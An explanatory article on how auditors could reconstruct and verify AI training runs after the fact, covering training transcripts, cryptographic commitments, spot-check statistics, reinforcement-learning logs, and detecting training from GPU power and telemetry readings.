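# Reconstructing AI training runs from hardware records after the fact

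## What it means to reconstruct a training run

Reconstructing a training run means working out, after an AI model has been trained, how much arithmetic the chips did to produce it, by what method, and on what data. The auditor might be a regulator looking into a company, or an inspector sent by one state to check another under a treaty. The run is over by then, so the auditor has to work from the finished model, whatever records the hardware kept, and the developer's account of its own work.

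Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the wider verification problem into two tasks. An auditor has to check that the computing a developer declares is what the developer claims, and that the developer has declared all of it. They limit both tasks to large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for multiple months. Reconstruction is mainly useful for checking declared work, but it also helps detect undeclared work, since a chip whose records match no declared run needs an explanation. So far, researchers have tried parts of the technique on small models, or on models that are answering queries rather than learning. There is no known published demonstration on a frontier training run.

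### One step, repeated

An AI model of the kind at issue is a long list of numbers, the weights, plus a recipe for turning an input into an output with them. Training usually starts from random weights and nudges them over and over. At each step the training program takes a batch (a small group of examples from the data), runs the model on it, and scores how wrong the outputs are. That score is the loss. The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved, and shifts each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the basic version like this:

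W_new = W_old − η × gradient

Here W stands for the weights, and η is the learning rate, a setting that fixes how long the stride is.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts y by multiplying x by w. If w is 2 and the batch holds one example, x = 1 and y = 5, the model predicts 2, which is 3 too low. With squared error as the loss, the gradient is −6, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight from 2 to 2.6. The model's next prediction for this example will be closer to 5. Training a large model repeats this kind of update on billions of weights, for thousands or millions of steps.

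Real training programs carry some extra baggage. Most of them keep an optimizer state alongside the weights; the popular Adam method, for instance, stores running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to adjust each stride. Chance comes in as well, through the initial weights and the shuffling of the data. So does the hardware. In general form, then:

new state = update(old state, data batch, settings, random and hardware effects)

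Earlier steps affect the rest of a training run only through the state they leave behind. Anyone with the full state at step 10,000 and all later inputs can continue the run without knowing anything about the first 10,000 steps. Developers already rely on this when they save checkpoints, which are copies of the full state, so that they can resume a crashed run. An auditor can also start partway through a run.

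The chips that do this arithmetic are accelerators, such as GPUs, and a large model doesn't fit on one of them. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, with the model's state split over groups of 128 chips. Engineers combine several ways of dividing the work. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists data parallelism (different chips process different parts of the batch), tensor parallelism (several chips share the arithmetic of one layer), pipeline parallelism (different chips hold different layers) and others. A record made at one chip therefore usually covers only part of the model.

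How the work is divided among chips can also change the run. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) used two chips in all its experiments because its program distributed the data according to the number of chips. Adding a chip would have changed which examples shared a batch, even with the same data, batch size and random seed (the number that starts the program's random choices). The remaining differences between runs came from how chips round their sums.

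### How much an auditor might want to know

"What happened in this run?" can be a modest question or a very demanding one.

In the most modest kind of reconstruction, the auditor wants to know only that training took place and at what scale. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, which would take one Nvidia H100 chip about 3,640 days at full speed. To enforce a rule that developers must report runs above some size, an auditor needs little more than such an operation count.

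An auditor may also need to establish what kind of model the developer trained, such as a language model, and how. The model might have learned by predicting text, or by reinforcement learning, where the program rewards the model for good attempts at a task. Shavit gives the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning as an example of something a rule might cover.

The most demanding kind of reconstruction recovers exactly which data the run used, in which order, and with which settings. An auditor would need something close to this to determine whether the training text included code for breaking into computers, another of Shavit's examples. Some rules would draw on all of this information at once. For example, Shavit imagines a rule that bars a model with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on writing code from exceeding a set score on certain tests.

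### Recovering a run and matching one

If an auditor of the earlier one-weight model has records showing that w went from 2 to 2.6 in one step, those records don't determine the training example. It could have been x = 1 and y = 5, or x = 3 and y = 7, since both give a gradient of −6. Any x except zero works with a suitable y. If the learning rate was 0.2 rather than 0.1, a different set of examples fits the records.

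Reconstructing a training run is an inverse problem. It requires reasoning backwards from a result to its causes, and many sets of causes can fit the same result. This remains true at larger scale, because a training step uses only the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have almost the same average. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) replaced examples in a batch with others and got nearly the same update, using standard models and datasets. They compare training to building a castle from borrowed Lego bricks. If two friends own identical bricks, nobody can tell from the castle whose were used. The researchers conclude that even a complete series of checkpoints can't formally prove that the developer left a given example out.

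Few substitute examples would work, because each has to push all of a real model's many weights the right way at once. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) estimate how few in *The Measure of Deception*. If the substitute's gradient has to match within a tolerance ε, the set of examples that qualify shrinks roughly as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in one example and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With ε at 0.01 and d − r at 100, that is 10^−100, ignoring constants. An ordinary example would almost never qualify by chance, so a cheat would have to use strange data, which Dixit and colleagues expect statistical tests to detect. The proofs rely on some regularity assumptions about the model. They show that few examples fit, but they don't give an auditor who has only the records a way to find one.

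If the developer must first say how the model was trained, the auditor only has to check that claim. Suppose the developer claims that the example was x = 1 and y = 5, with a learning rate of 0.1. The auditor starts at 2, computes the step, and checks whether the result is 2.6. Had the developer claimed y = 4, the result would have been 2.4 and the claim would have failed. Nearly all serious proposals involve this kind of matching problem. The developer hands over a training transcript (the code and settings, the data in order, and the checkpoints), and the auditor tests it against a record that the developer couldn't tamper with.

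Even a record that is useless for recovery can be excellent for matching. Shavit gives the example of a shard of weights copied from one chip's memory. The shard is useless by itself because the auditor doesn't know the other shards or even how many there are. But it could have taken far more than 2 to the power of a million values, even with every weight rounded to a single bit, so a false transcript has no real chance of producing it by accident.

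A developer might still arrive at the same result deliberately. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets out two conditions for the auditor. Faithfulness requires that the auditor can tell if the checkpoints in a transcript could not have come from the training it describes. The false claim of y = 4 is an example of such a mismatch. Uniqueness requires that the developer cannot find a different dataset that would lead to the same weights. The claim of x = 3 and y = 7 is a lie that satisfies the arithmetic. The crudest lie of this type is to declare that the run started from the finished weights, so that there was no training to report. Rules therefore have to limit which runs are acceptable, for example by requiring the starting weights to come from a known random-number generator.

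Choi and colleagues point out that a government that routinely repeated whole training runs to audit them would spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. The proposals therefore check samples. In *SciCheck* (2026), the auditor re-runs randomly chosen stretches of training. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a customer picks some layers and steps of the model, and protected hardware recomputes only those. Testing only the finished model would take even less computing, but *OVIG* (2026) notes that such methods can't by themselves establish that the developer followed the declared process.

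Recovery is still useful for coarse questions. Whichever example moved w from 2 to 2.6, a training step happened. Likewise, the same power reading might come from many different runs, all of them large. Records alone are therefore most useful for estimating a run's scale and are little help in identifying its exact data.

### Hashes and commitments

Matching requires a record that nobody can alter later, but developers will not hand over their weights and data in advance. Cryptographic hashes provide such a record without revealing the files. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters whether the input is a single word or a checkpoint of several terabytes. A tiny change to the input scrambles the whole output, so the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical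 way to find two inputs with the same hash, or to recover an input from its hash except by guessing inputs and hashing each one.

Suppose a developer finishes a list of training batches in March and gives the auditor only the hash. The auditor now holds 64 characters that reveal nothing useful about the data. In June the auditor asks for the list, hashes what arrives, and compares. If the developer has changed a single example in the meantime, the strings will differ. That is a commitment: the hash pins the data down in March without showing it to anyone. (Guessing does work on short or predictable inputs, "hello" being a fine example, so a careful developer mixes in some random characters first. Nobody is going to guess a terabyte of weights.)

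The hash can come from the hardware instead of the developer. Shavit proposes that the chips hash pieces of their own memory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on the cables that link a data centre to the outside world. The auditor receives the hashes of the traffic, the developer stores the traffic itself, and the auditor can later demand any part of it for checking inside a secure facility.

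Shavit suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training begins. A cheat then can't pick x = 3 and y = 7 to get a weight of 2.6, because nobody knows yet that the weight will be 2.6. Shavit concedes that it isn't obvious how to extend this to some kinds of reinforcement learning, where the training data doesn't exist until the run produces it. The choice of what to check has to come after the commitment, so that a cheat can't tailor the commitment to the check. *SciCheck* picks the stretches to check using a random number generated only after the developer has committed.

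Auditors can use a hash to confirm that they have the file the developer recorded, but not that its contents are true. If an auditor re-runs a stretch of training and even one weight differs in its last digit, the new hash will look nothing like the old one. Honest re-runs do differ in this way, so a mismatch there proves nothing, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out. To judge a re-run, auditors have to measure how far apart the two results are.

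### The developer who won't risk being caught

These proposals don't make cheating impossible, or claim to. Shavit and Choi et al. both assume a developer who lies only if the lie will probably go undetected. This assumption resembles one from cryptography. Cryptographers had tended to plan either for participants who follow the rules or for malicious ones who will do anything, and protection against the malicious kind is inefficient. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell described a type in between, the covert adversary, who will break any rule but doesn't want to be caught.

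Spot checks can be enough against such a developer. If a fraction p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing misreporting in one record out of a thousand, however many records there are in total. A developer who dreads exposure is unlikely to take that risk. Shavit adds that auditors can keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that the developer has to commit to an account without knowing how it will be examined. Refusing to cooperate doesn't help the developer, because the auditor can treat a refusal as a sign of guilt.

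Much depends on the assumption that the adversary is covert, though. A government that wants a forbidden model badly enough, and doesn't mind being found out once it has the model, isn't covert, and a 96 per cent chance of detection won't stop it. A covert adversary may also be well funded. Shavit allows for a developer who would spend more on forging a transcript than the original run cost.

### Where the idea came from

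Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, which re-runs parts of training as a check, in 2021. It was meant to let the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it, and to let someone who hires strangers to train a model check that they did the work. The method was designed to catch outsiders who tried to fake a training history with less computation than the training itself required. In 2023 Shavit combined it with logs kept by the chips, in order to check on developers. A developer with something to hide knows exactly what happened in the real run and can use that knowledge to construct a false one. Shavit judged this problem harder and left it open. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) recounts how others had meanwhile found ways to fake the original proofs with little computation. Choi and colleagues developed tests of the training data to counter the published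 attacks that could work at scale. They tried the tests on small language models and offered them as an opening proposal, without proof that they would catch a cleverer forgery.

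## The information that fixes what a run computed

To replay a stretch of training, an auditor needs everything that affected the arithmetic during that stretch. Some of this information never reaches an accelerator. Each accelerator has a host, an ordinary computer that reads and shuffles the data, launches the calculations and writes the logs. The learning-rate schedule and the order of the data may exist only on the host, so even with a perfect record of what the accelerators did, the auditor would still need the developer's own files.

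### The training transcript

Shavit defines the training transcript as a set with three members:

T = {M, D, W}

M is the metadata needed to reproduce the run, including the random seed, the loss function and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size). D is the training data, as an ordered sequence of batches. W is the series of checkpoints.

On a machine that always rounded the same way, W would be redundant, because M and D would determine every checkpoint. An auditor wants W anyway, partly because a replay that begins from the developer's own checkpoint stops small hardware differences from building up over months. Choi and colleagues write the replay of one segment as

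Ŵ_i = R(W_{i−1}, Π_i, c; M)

Here R is the training procedure, Π_i is the ordered data that the developer claims to have used between checkpoints i − 1 and i, and Ŵ_i is the auditor's result, which the auditor compares with W_i. The remaining input, c, is hardware noise, the only input that the transcript doesn't contain. It shrinks as M gets more detailed. If M leaves out how many chips shared the work, for instance, c includes the effect of that choice.

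*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust for training data. It treats each checkpoint as a triple (W_i, I_i, A_i), where W_i is the weights, I_i is the indices of the data used to produce them, and A_i is auxiliary information such as the optimizer state.

Under Shavit's definition, a transcript can be slightly wrong without being a forgery. It is forged only if the number of inserted or deleted examples, or the distance between its hyperparameters and the real ones, reaches a threshold. Shavit leaves both thresholds open. Choi and colleagues accept that an auditor who checks only samples will almost certainly miss a lie about a few examples.

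### What a replay needs

The table below breaks M, D and W into ten kinds of information. A kernel is a small program that runs on the chip, a network tap copies or hashes the traffic on a cable, and attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity and software.

| Information | Does an accelerator hold it? | What could record it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights or seed | The weights, in pieces, until the first update | First checkpoint; hash of the seed | Later segments still replay, but the run may have begun with a trained model |
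| Code and kernels | Compiled kernels only | Memory snapshot that includes compiled code; hash of the source code | No replay |
| Hyperparameters | At most the current step's values | Hash of the settings file | The same data lead to different weights |
| Data in exact order | One batch at a time, briefly | Developer's data log; network tap on the link that delivers the data | No replay |
| Optimizer state | Usually, in pieces | Checkpoint; memory snapshot | The first replayed steps have the wrong size and direction |
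| Random-number state | Partly; the host has the rest | Checkpoint | Random choices come out differently |
| Division of work over chips | Each chip has its own share; the host has the plan | Launch settings; traffic between chips | Different rounding, and sometimes different batches |
| Hardware model | Built in | Chip inventory; attestation | Small differences in the arithmetic |
| Software versions | Compiled code only | Hash of the installed software; attestation | Small differences, or code that won't run |
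| Restarts after failures | No | Host logs; gaps in power readings or activity counters | The chips did work that the transcript doesn't explain |

If the developer generates the starting weights from a seed with a public random-number generator, a few bytes can be stored instead of terabytes. Choi and colleagues compute the seed from a hash of the dataset plus a 32-bit number the developer chooses, and use the same seed to fix the data order.

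Replaying a run requires the optimizer state, which is easy to overlook because the finished model works without it. Suppose an auditor has the weights at step 10,000 but not Adam's running averages, and restarts with the averages at zero. Adam divides its average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. On the first step after a reset, both averages reflect a single gradient g (Adam corrects for the short history), so the ratio is g/|g|, which is 1 or −1. Every weight with a nonzero gradient then moves by about the full learning rate, including weights that barely moved in the real run because their gradients had been cancelling out for hundreds of steps. The replay could then fail to match the next checkpoint, making an honest developer appear to have cheated.

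A training program can use random numbers in its arithmetic as well as to shuffle its data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a training program that rounds some gradients at random before the chips exchange them, which halves the traffic. A value three-tenths of the way from one storable number to the next is rounded up 30 per cent of the time and down otherwise. To repeat such a step exactly, an auditor needs the state of the random-number generator at that point. The original seed is enough only if the auditor can also work out how many random numbers the program had drawn by then.

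The hardware model, the software versions and the division of work matter mostly because they affect rounding. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* lists what an auditor must know to replay inference (running a finished model) exactly: the chip model, the exact weights, the division of work among the chips, the software versions and any custom kernels, and the batch size at every pass. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment. In ordinary training the developer sets it in advance, so a line or two in the settings records it.

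The record has to include the exact software release and platform. PyTorch, a widely used training library, has a deterministic mode, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the mode's guarantee covers only one release on one platform. The record also has to include the number of chips, because changing it can change the results. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) needed special kernels that fix the order of the sums to get identical results from different numbers of chips.

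Restarts cause a different problem, because a transcript normally describes the run that produced the final model. If a chip fails at step 10,400 and the developer goes back to the checkpoint from step 10,000, the chips have done 400 steps that don't lead to that model. If a chip copied part of its memory at step 10,200 of the abandoned attempt, that copy may not exactly match anything in the transcript, since the second attempt may have rounded differently or run on fewer chips. The developer may also have skipped some data the second time to try to avoid another failure.

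An auditor who wants to account for all of a developer's computing also needs records of the failed work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe data centres that keep a registry of what their chips did. The auditor re-runs part of the declared work, and the data centre then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Abandoned steps also use chip-hours, so a developer who could write off large amounts of time as "failed restarts" could hide a forbidden run in that time.

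### Who stores what, and for how long

Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters (weights) on 20 trillion tokens (word fragments) for 90 days and saves a checkpoint every hour. In one common setup with the Adam optimizer, each checkpoint stores 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight the chips compute with, 4 for a more precise copy that receives the updates, and 8 for Adam's two running averages.

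| What | Calculation | Size | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 1 trillion × 14 bytes | 14 TB | Developer |
| All checkpoints | 90 × 24 × 14 TB | about 30 PB | Developer |
| Training data | 20 trillion × 4 bytes | 80 TB | Developer |
| Checkpoint hashes | 90 × 24 × 32 bytes | about 70 kB | Both parties |

(The 64 characters of a SHA-256 hash take up 32 bytes in raw form.)

The checkpoints take up almost 400 times as much storage as the data. Some of this is redundant, because the 2-byte weight is normally a rounded version of the 4-byte copy. Storing only the other 12 bytes per parameter would bring the total down to about 26 PB. Saving once a day instead of once an hour would cut the original 30 PB to 1.26 PB, but each segment would then take the auditor longer to replay. A cluster with a hundredth of the developer's computing power can replay one segment in about 100 hours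 with hourly checkpoints, but needs 100 days with daily ones. To avoid this, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer retrain a chosen segment on its own cluster, saving checkpoints closer together until the pieces are small enough for the auditor to replay.

The auditor's share of the storage is only 70 kB. Under Cankaya's design, a developer that can't produce a file matching a hash fails the check outright.

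How long the developer must keep everything depends on when the auditor may ask for it. Shavit has the developer keep transcripts until inspection, and in his worked figures the goal is to catch a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. The developer would then have to keep the first checkpoint of a 90-day run for about 120 days. Shavit also requires a transcript for every run that used an inspected chip, however small, because an auditor who finds a piece of a model in the chip's memory can't tell whether it came from a large run or a small one without the matching transcript.

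Cankaya wants auditors to be able to return to old records with better software, because a cheat would then have to anticipate tests that don't exist yet. That is a reason to keep the 30 PB for years. Alternatively, the auditor could choose a random sample as soon as the run ends and let the developer delete the rest. Fifty segments need at most 100 checkpoints, or 1.4 PB, but the auditor could not check any other part of the run later.

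### When the run makes its own data

In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the current model attempts a task in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it reads files and runs commands. The training program scores the attempt, for instance by how many software tests the model's code passes, and uses the attempts and their scores to update the weights. The updated model then makes the next attempts.

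Choi and colleagues' defence against substitute datasets and the commitments that Shavit proposes both need the data before training starts, so they can't cover these attempts. The developer can still commit to the tasks. In the coding runs that *Sandman* (2026) describes, each task comes with a description of a software problem, a specified version of the code, an image for building the sandbox, and tests, all of which exist before the model makes its first attempt.

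Repeating an attempt later may not give the same data, even with the same model. Huang and colleagues let sandboxes download software packages from outside servers when a task requires it, and those servers may offer newer versions by the time of an audit. Files the model edited and services it started also affect every later command. The system in *Rufus-Air* (2026) destroys each sandbox, and the evidence in it, when the attempt ends. One unit of DeepSeek's platform serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, so preserving them all for an auditor looks impractical. Saving the image, the commands and the replies is more realistic.

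Timing also affects the training data. In *Orchard* (2026), an attempt ends if it runs past a time limit, a crashed sandbox may get more memory on the next try, and the program adds small random delays so that hundreds of sandboxes don't all start at once. A busy network could therefore change which attempts finish and are used for training.

The auditor doesn't need to repeat the attempts to check the update. Once the developer has logged the attempts, their scores and the order in which training used them, the step from one checkpoint to the next is an ordinary replay. The log has to be exact, though, and *Rufus-Air* explains why saving the text of an attempt isn't enough. A model might have produced "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", while a program that splits the saved text again might get "unh" and "appy". The model would then be training on tokens it didn't generate. Its system therefore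 passes the original token numbers to the trainer, along with the probability that the model gave each token and a mask that marks which tokens count towards the loss.

The trainer needs the old probabilities because the model may have changed since the attempt. If the model produced a token with probability 0.10 and the current version gives it 0.12, the trainer can multiply that token's effect on the update by 0.12/0.10, or 1.2. *Motif 3* (2026) uses this correction and limits the multiplier to between 0.2 and 5. An auditor can't safely recompute the old probability from the old weights because, as *MintAct* (2026) notes, the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them can give slightly different numbers even when the weights are nominally identical.

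Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) records these choices for every token, and such logs can get large. A model with 60 mixture-of-experts layers that picks 8 experts in each makes 480 choices per token. At one byte per choice, the log for a trillion tokens would take up 480 TB, compared with 4 TB for the token IDs.

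Many recent systems are asynchronous: some chips generate attempts while others train, so that nobody waits for the slowest attempt. A single batch can then contain work by several versions of the model. *DORA* (2026) states the usual limit as

v(θ) − v(w_i) ≤ K

where v(θ) is the version number of the model in training, v(w_i) is that of the model that made attempt i, and K is the largest gap allowed. With K = 2, a model at version 50 can learn from attempts by version 48 but not version 47. *Motif 3* tags each attempt with the version that generated it and the training step that may use it.

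One version tag per attempt isn't enough if the weights change partway through, because an auditor then needs to know which version produced each token. *Li²SAO* (2026) studies a system that pauses unfinished attempts, loads the new weights and continues from the same token. *Motif 3* also updates the weights partway through an attempt, and it keeps the intermediate results of the earlier tokens in memory. Later tokens then depend on both the new weights and results computed with the old ones, so an exact replay has to recreate that combination.

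To confirm that the model produced the logged attempts, an auditor needs the weights of every version involved. For a trillion-parameter model at 2 bytes per weight, storing a thousand versions would take 2 PB. The auditor can instead recompute a missing version by replaying the updates from the nearest checkpoint.

That check matters because a developer could falsify the log. It could insert text written by a human or a stronger model and label it as the model's own, or discard attempts it didn't like and blame time limits. The log should therefore cover discarded attempts too. Reproducing the model's side of the work is becoming easier. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the teams behind SGLang, a program for running language models, and slime, a training framework, achieved fully reproducible reinforcement learning. *Detent* (2026) claims attempts that match bit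 for bit at close to normal speed.

The environment's side is harder because the sandboxes may run on ordinary processors, which accelerator records don't cover. But at DeepSeek, every request from the training machines to the sandboxes passes through a single gateway. Huang and colleagues built it for security, since the sandboxes run untrusted code written by the model. An auditor could also use the gateway to record the model's requests and the sandboxes' responses.

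### Models with a history

Shavit's rule that every run must start from known random weights also stops a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Taken literally, the rule would forbid fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on more specialised data.

The transcripts can instead form a chain, in which each stage's starting weights must have the same hash as the previous stage's final weights. This works better if the developer hashes the weights separately from the optimizer state, because a new stage often begins with a fresh optimizer, which would change the hash of the whole checkpoint even if the weights were the same. Choi and colleagues' method works for such a chain as long as each dataset is complete before its stage begins. The developer computes a new seed from each dataset and continues from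 the current weights.

A developer that starts from a downloaded model can prove which file it used, but it may know nothing about how the original developer trained the model. Some developers publish these details. For example, the research group EleutherAI released both the checkpoints and the exact data order for its Pythia models, which allowed Choi and colleagues to run their tests on them.

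Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student can start from random weights, so its chain of checkpoints looks complete even though much of its ability came from the teacher. An auditor who counts only the student's training will miss the computing that went into the teacher, so the transcript has to identify the teacher and link to its history. The student may also learn from the teacher's full set of probabilities rather than just its chosen tokens. With 100,000 possible tokens at 2 bytes each, storing those probabilities takes 200 kB per position, or 200 PB for a trillion positions. Keeping the teacher's weights and running it again would take far less storage.

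Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and uses no batches or gradients. A weight that is 2.6 in one parent model and 2.4 in the other becomes 2.5 in the merged model. The auditor can check the whole calculation if the developer supplies the parent models and the recipe. Without them, merging is easy to miss, because it takes only a few operations per weight and would hardly show up in a record of chip activity.

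A merged model has more than one parent model, which complicates any limit on total computing. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^24 operations, and two fine-tuned versions took another 1 × 10^24 each before the developer merged them. The total is 10^25 operations. An auditor who adds up the full history of each parent will get 1.8 × 10^25, because this counts the base model twice. An auditor who counts only the last stage of training will get 2 × 10^24.

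## What power readings and activity counters reveal

Data centres already record telemetry, the routine measurements that chips and power equipment produce as they work, to spot overheating and failing chips. NVIDIA offers its customers a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects data on power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, hardware errors and the health of the links between chips. A small program on each of the customer's machines streams the readings to NVIDIA's cloud, where the customer can look up past power use and downtime.

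*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters that Nvidia has built into all its GPUs since the Pascal generation. They measure how busy the chip and its memory are, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the chip and its host. Reading them once a second didn't measurably slow the chips down. An earlier method that used more detailed counters added 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time.

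NVIDIA's description of its service gives no retention period, but the readings take up too little storage to justify deleting them early. Nine 4-byte readings a second from each of 20,000 chips would take up about 5.6 TB over 90 days, less than half the size of one 14 TB checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model.

A bigger problem is that the developer runs the software that reads the counters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that this software could report invented numbers or replay old readings from a permitted job. When the developer owns the hardware, Rahman and Tajdari's method therefore needs tamper-proof counters, signed readings, and a way to check the monitoring software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) says that these protections do not yet exist.

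Alternatively, the auditor can bring a sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single GPU and took 10 million samples a second. This method gives the auditor one signal instead of nine, but that signal doesn't pass through the developer's software. A meter on the power supply of a whole rack or building is easier to install, although it mixes the signals of many chips.

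### The rhythm of training

In each training step, a chip runs the model on a batch (the forward pass) and then computes the gradient (the backward pass), which takes about twice as much arithmetic. The weight update that follows mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the arithmetic units do little work and power briefly dips. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this dip helps most in recognising training.

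In a large run, the chips also have to exchange and combine their gradients before the next step, and they draw less power during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models the power of a whole facility as a cycle of computing and communicating that repeats about once a second. The chips go through this cycle together, so their power peaks coincide. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3 per cent of the power capacity spare, compared with about 21 per cent for inference.

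Inference has no backward pass and no weight update. The model first processes the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer token by token, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast memory can deliver the weights. Users send requests at irregular times, so a busy server's power use and activity don't rise and fall in a regular cycle.

The meter must take readings often enough to detect the beat. If power dips every 1.1 seconds and the meter takes one reading a second, the dips seem to come about every 10 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues needed at least two readings a second. Their detector cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then searches for a strong frequency that persists from piece to piece, with a penalty each time the frequency jumps. The search has to allow some movement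 because hot or failing chips can slow the whole run. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with a steady beat, but only 59 per cent when the beat drifted by about 0.1 cycles a second.

### From a trace to a label

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works on shorter recordings, typically 30 seconds long. For each one, it computes 166 numbers, called features. Most are simple statistics, such as the average and spread of each counter. Others measure how closely the power trace resembles a copy of itself shifted by 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or how fast the chip's memory filled up.

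The features go into a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the power varies by more than some amount, and its result counts as one vote. The researchers built the trees automatically from recordings with known labels. One forest classifies the work as AI or not. If it is AI, a second forest classifies it as training or inference. The researchers withheld the absolute levels of power and memory use from the second forest so that it had to rely on the shape of the trace.

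The shape of the readings matters because training and inference can load a chip in similar ways. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training set-ups on one GPU model, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different approach that needs no examples of training. The auditor records the GPU's supply current during the work that the developer has declared, such as inference and idling. A program learns the patterns in those recordings and flags anything that doesn't match. The table compares the main results.

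| Study | Recordings | Training recognised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters, 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, up to 8 chips at once | 98.9% (overall accuracy 98.2%) | 3.06% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current of one H200 GPU, 930 five-second traces | Overall accuracy 97%, on AI models new to the classifier | 2.4% or 100% of Kimpson's prompt-reading recordings, depending on the version |
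| Kimpson | Current of one H200 GPU, 23.4 hours, one small language model | 100% of undisguised training | 0.6% when generating text, 0.1% when idle |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole facility | At least 96% | 1%, set in advance |

These accuracies do not hold when a developer disguises the work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised only 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest disguises it had not been trained on.

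Honest workloads also trigger false alarms. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent produces about 88 false alarms per chip per day. Kimpson reduced these by raising an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong, which left one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, 20,000 chips would produce more than 2,200 false alarms an hour. An auditor would have to combine evidence from many chips, and none of these studies tested a real cluster of that size.

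Classifiers can also mislabel legitimate work of a kind missing from the examples they learned from. Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions of their classifier, built from different sets of examples. On Kimpson's recordings of a model reading prompts, one version labelled 2.4 per cent as training and the other labelled all of them as training. Kimpson's own method flagged every prompt-reading window when the reference recordings left that activity out. It did worse when idling was missing from the recordings it learned from but present in those used to set its alarm threshold. The threshold rose so high that the method raised no false alarms but missed nearly all training. The auditor therefore has to test the monitor with known training runs from time to time, because a lack of alarms might mean that it is broken.

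Detecting a training pattern does not prove that a model was trained. Kimpson recorded training runs that discarded every update, leaving the model unchanged, and the method flagged them just like real training. The facility detector will also respond to any other machinery with a similar rhythm. Reinforcement learning makes training and inference harder to distinguish, because the chips that generate attempts are doing inference even though the attempts become training data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the two may become harder to separate as their computations grow more alike.

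### Estimating the amount of computation

Once an auditor knows which chips took part in a run and for how long, one multiplication gives the scale:

operations = chips × time × peak rate × utilisation

Suppose 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, train a model for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. If they achieve 40 per cent of their peak rate, the total is

20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25

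That is about 200 times Shavit's figure for GPT-3. The total is 4.7 × 10^25 at 30 per cent utilisation and 7.8 × 10^25 at 50 per cent.

An auditor can get the chip count from an inventory and the running time from power readings. A chip's peak rate depends on the number format. An A100, a GPU from 2020, can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers, so an auditor who assumes the wrong format could get the peak rate wrong by a factor of two.

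Utilisation is even harder to determine, partly because the counter of that name measures the share of time in which the chip was running any program. A chip can show 100 per cent on this counter while doing only 40 per cent of the arithmetic it is capable of.

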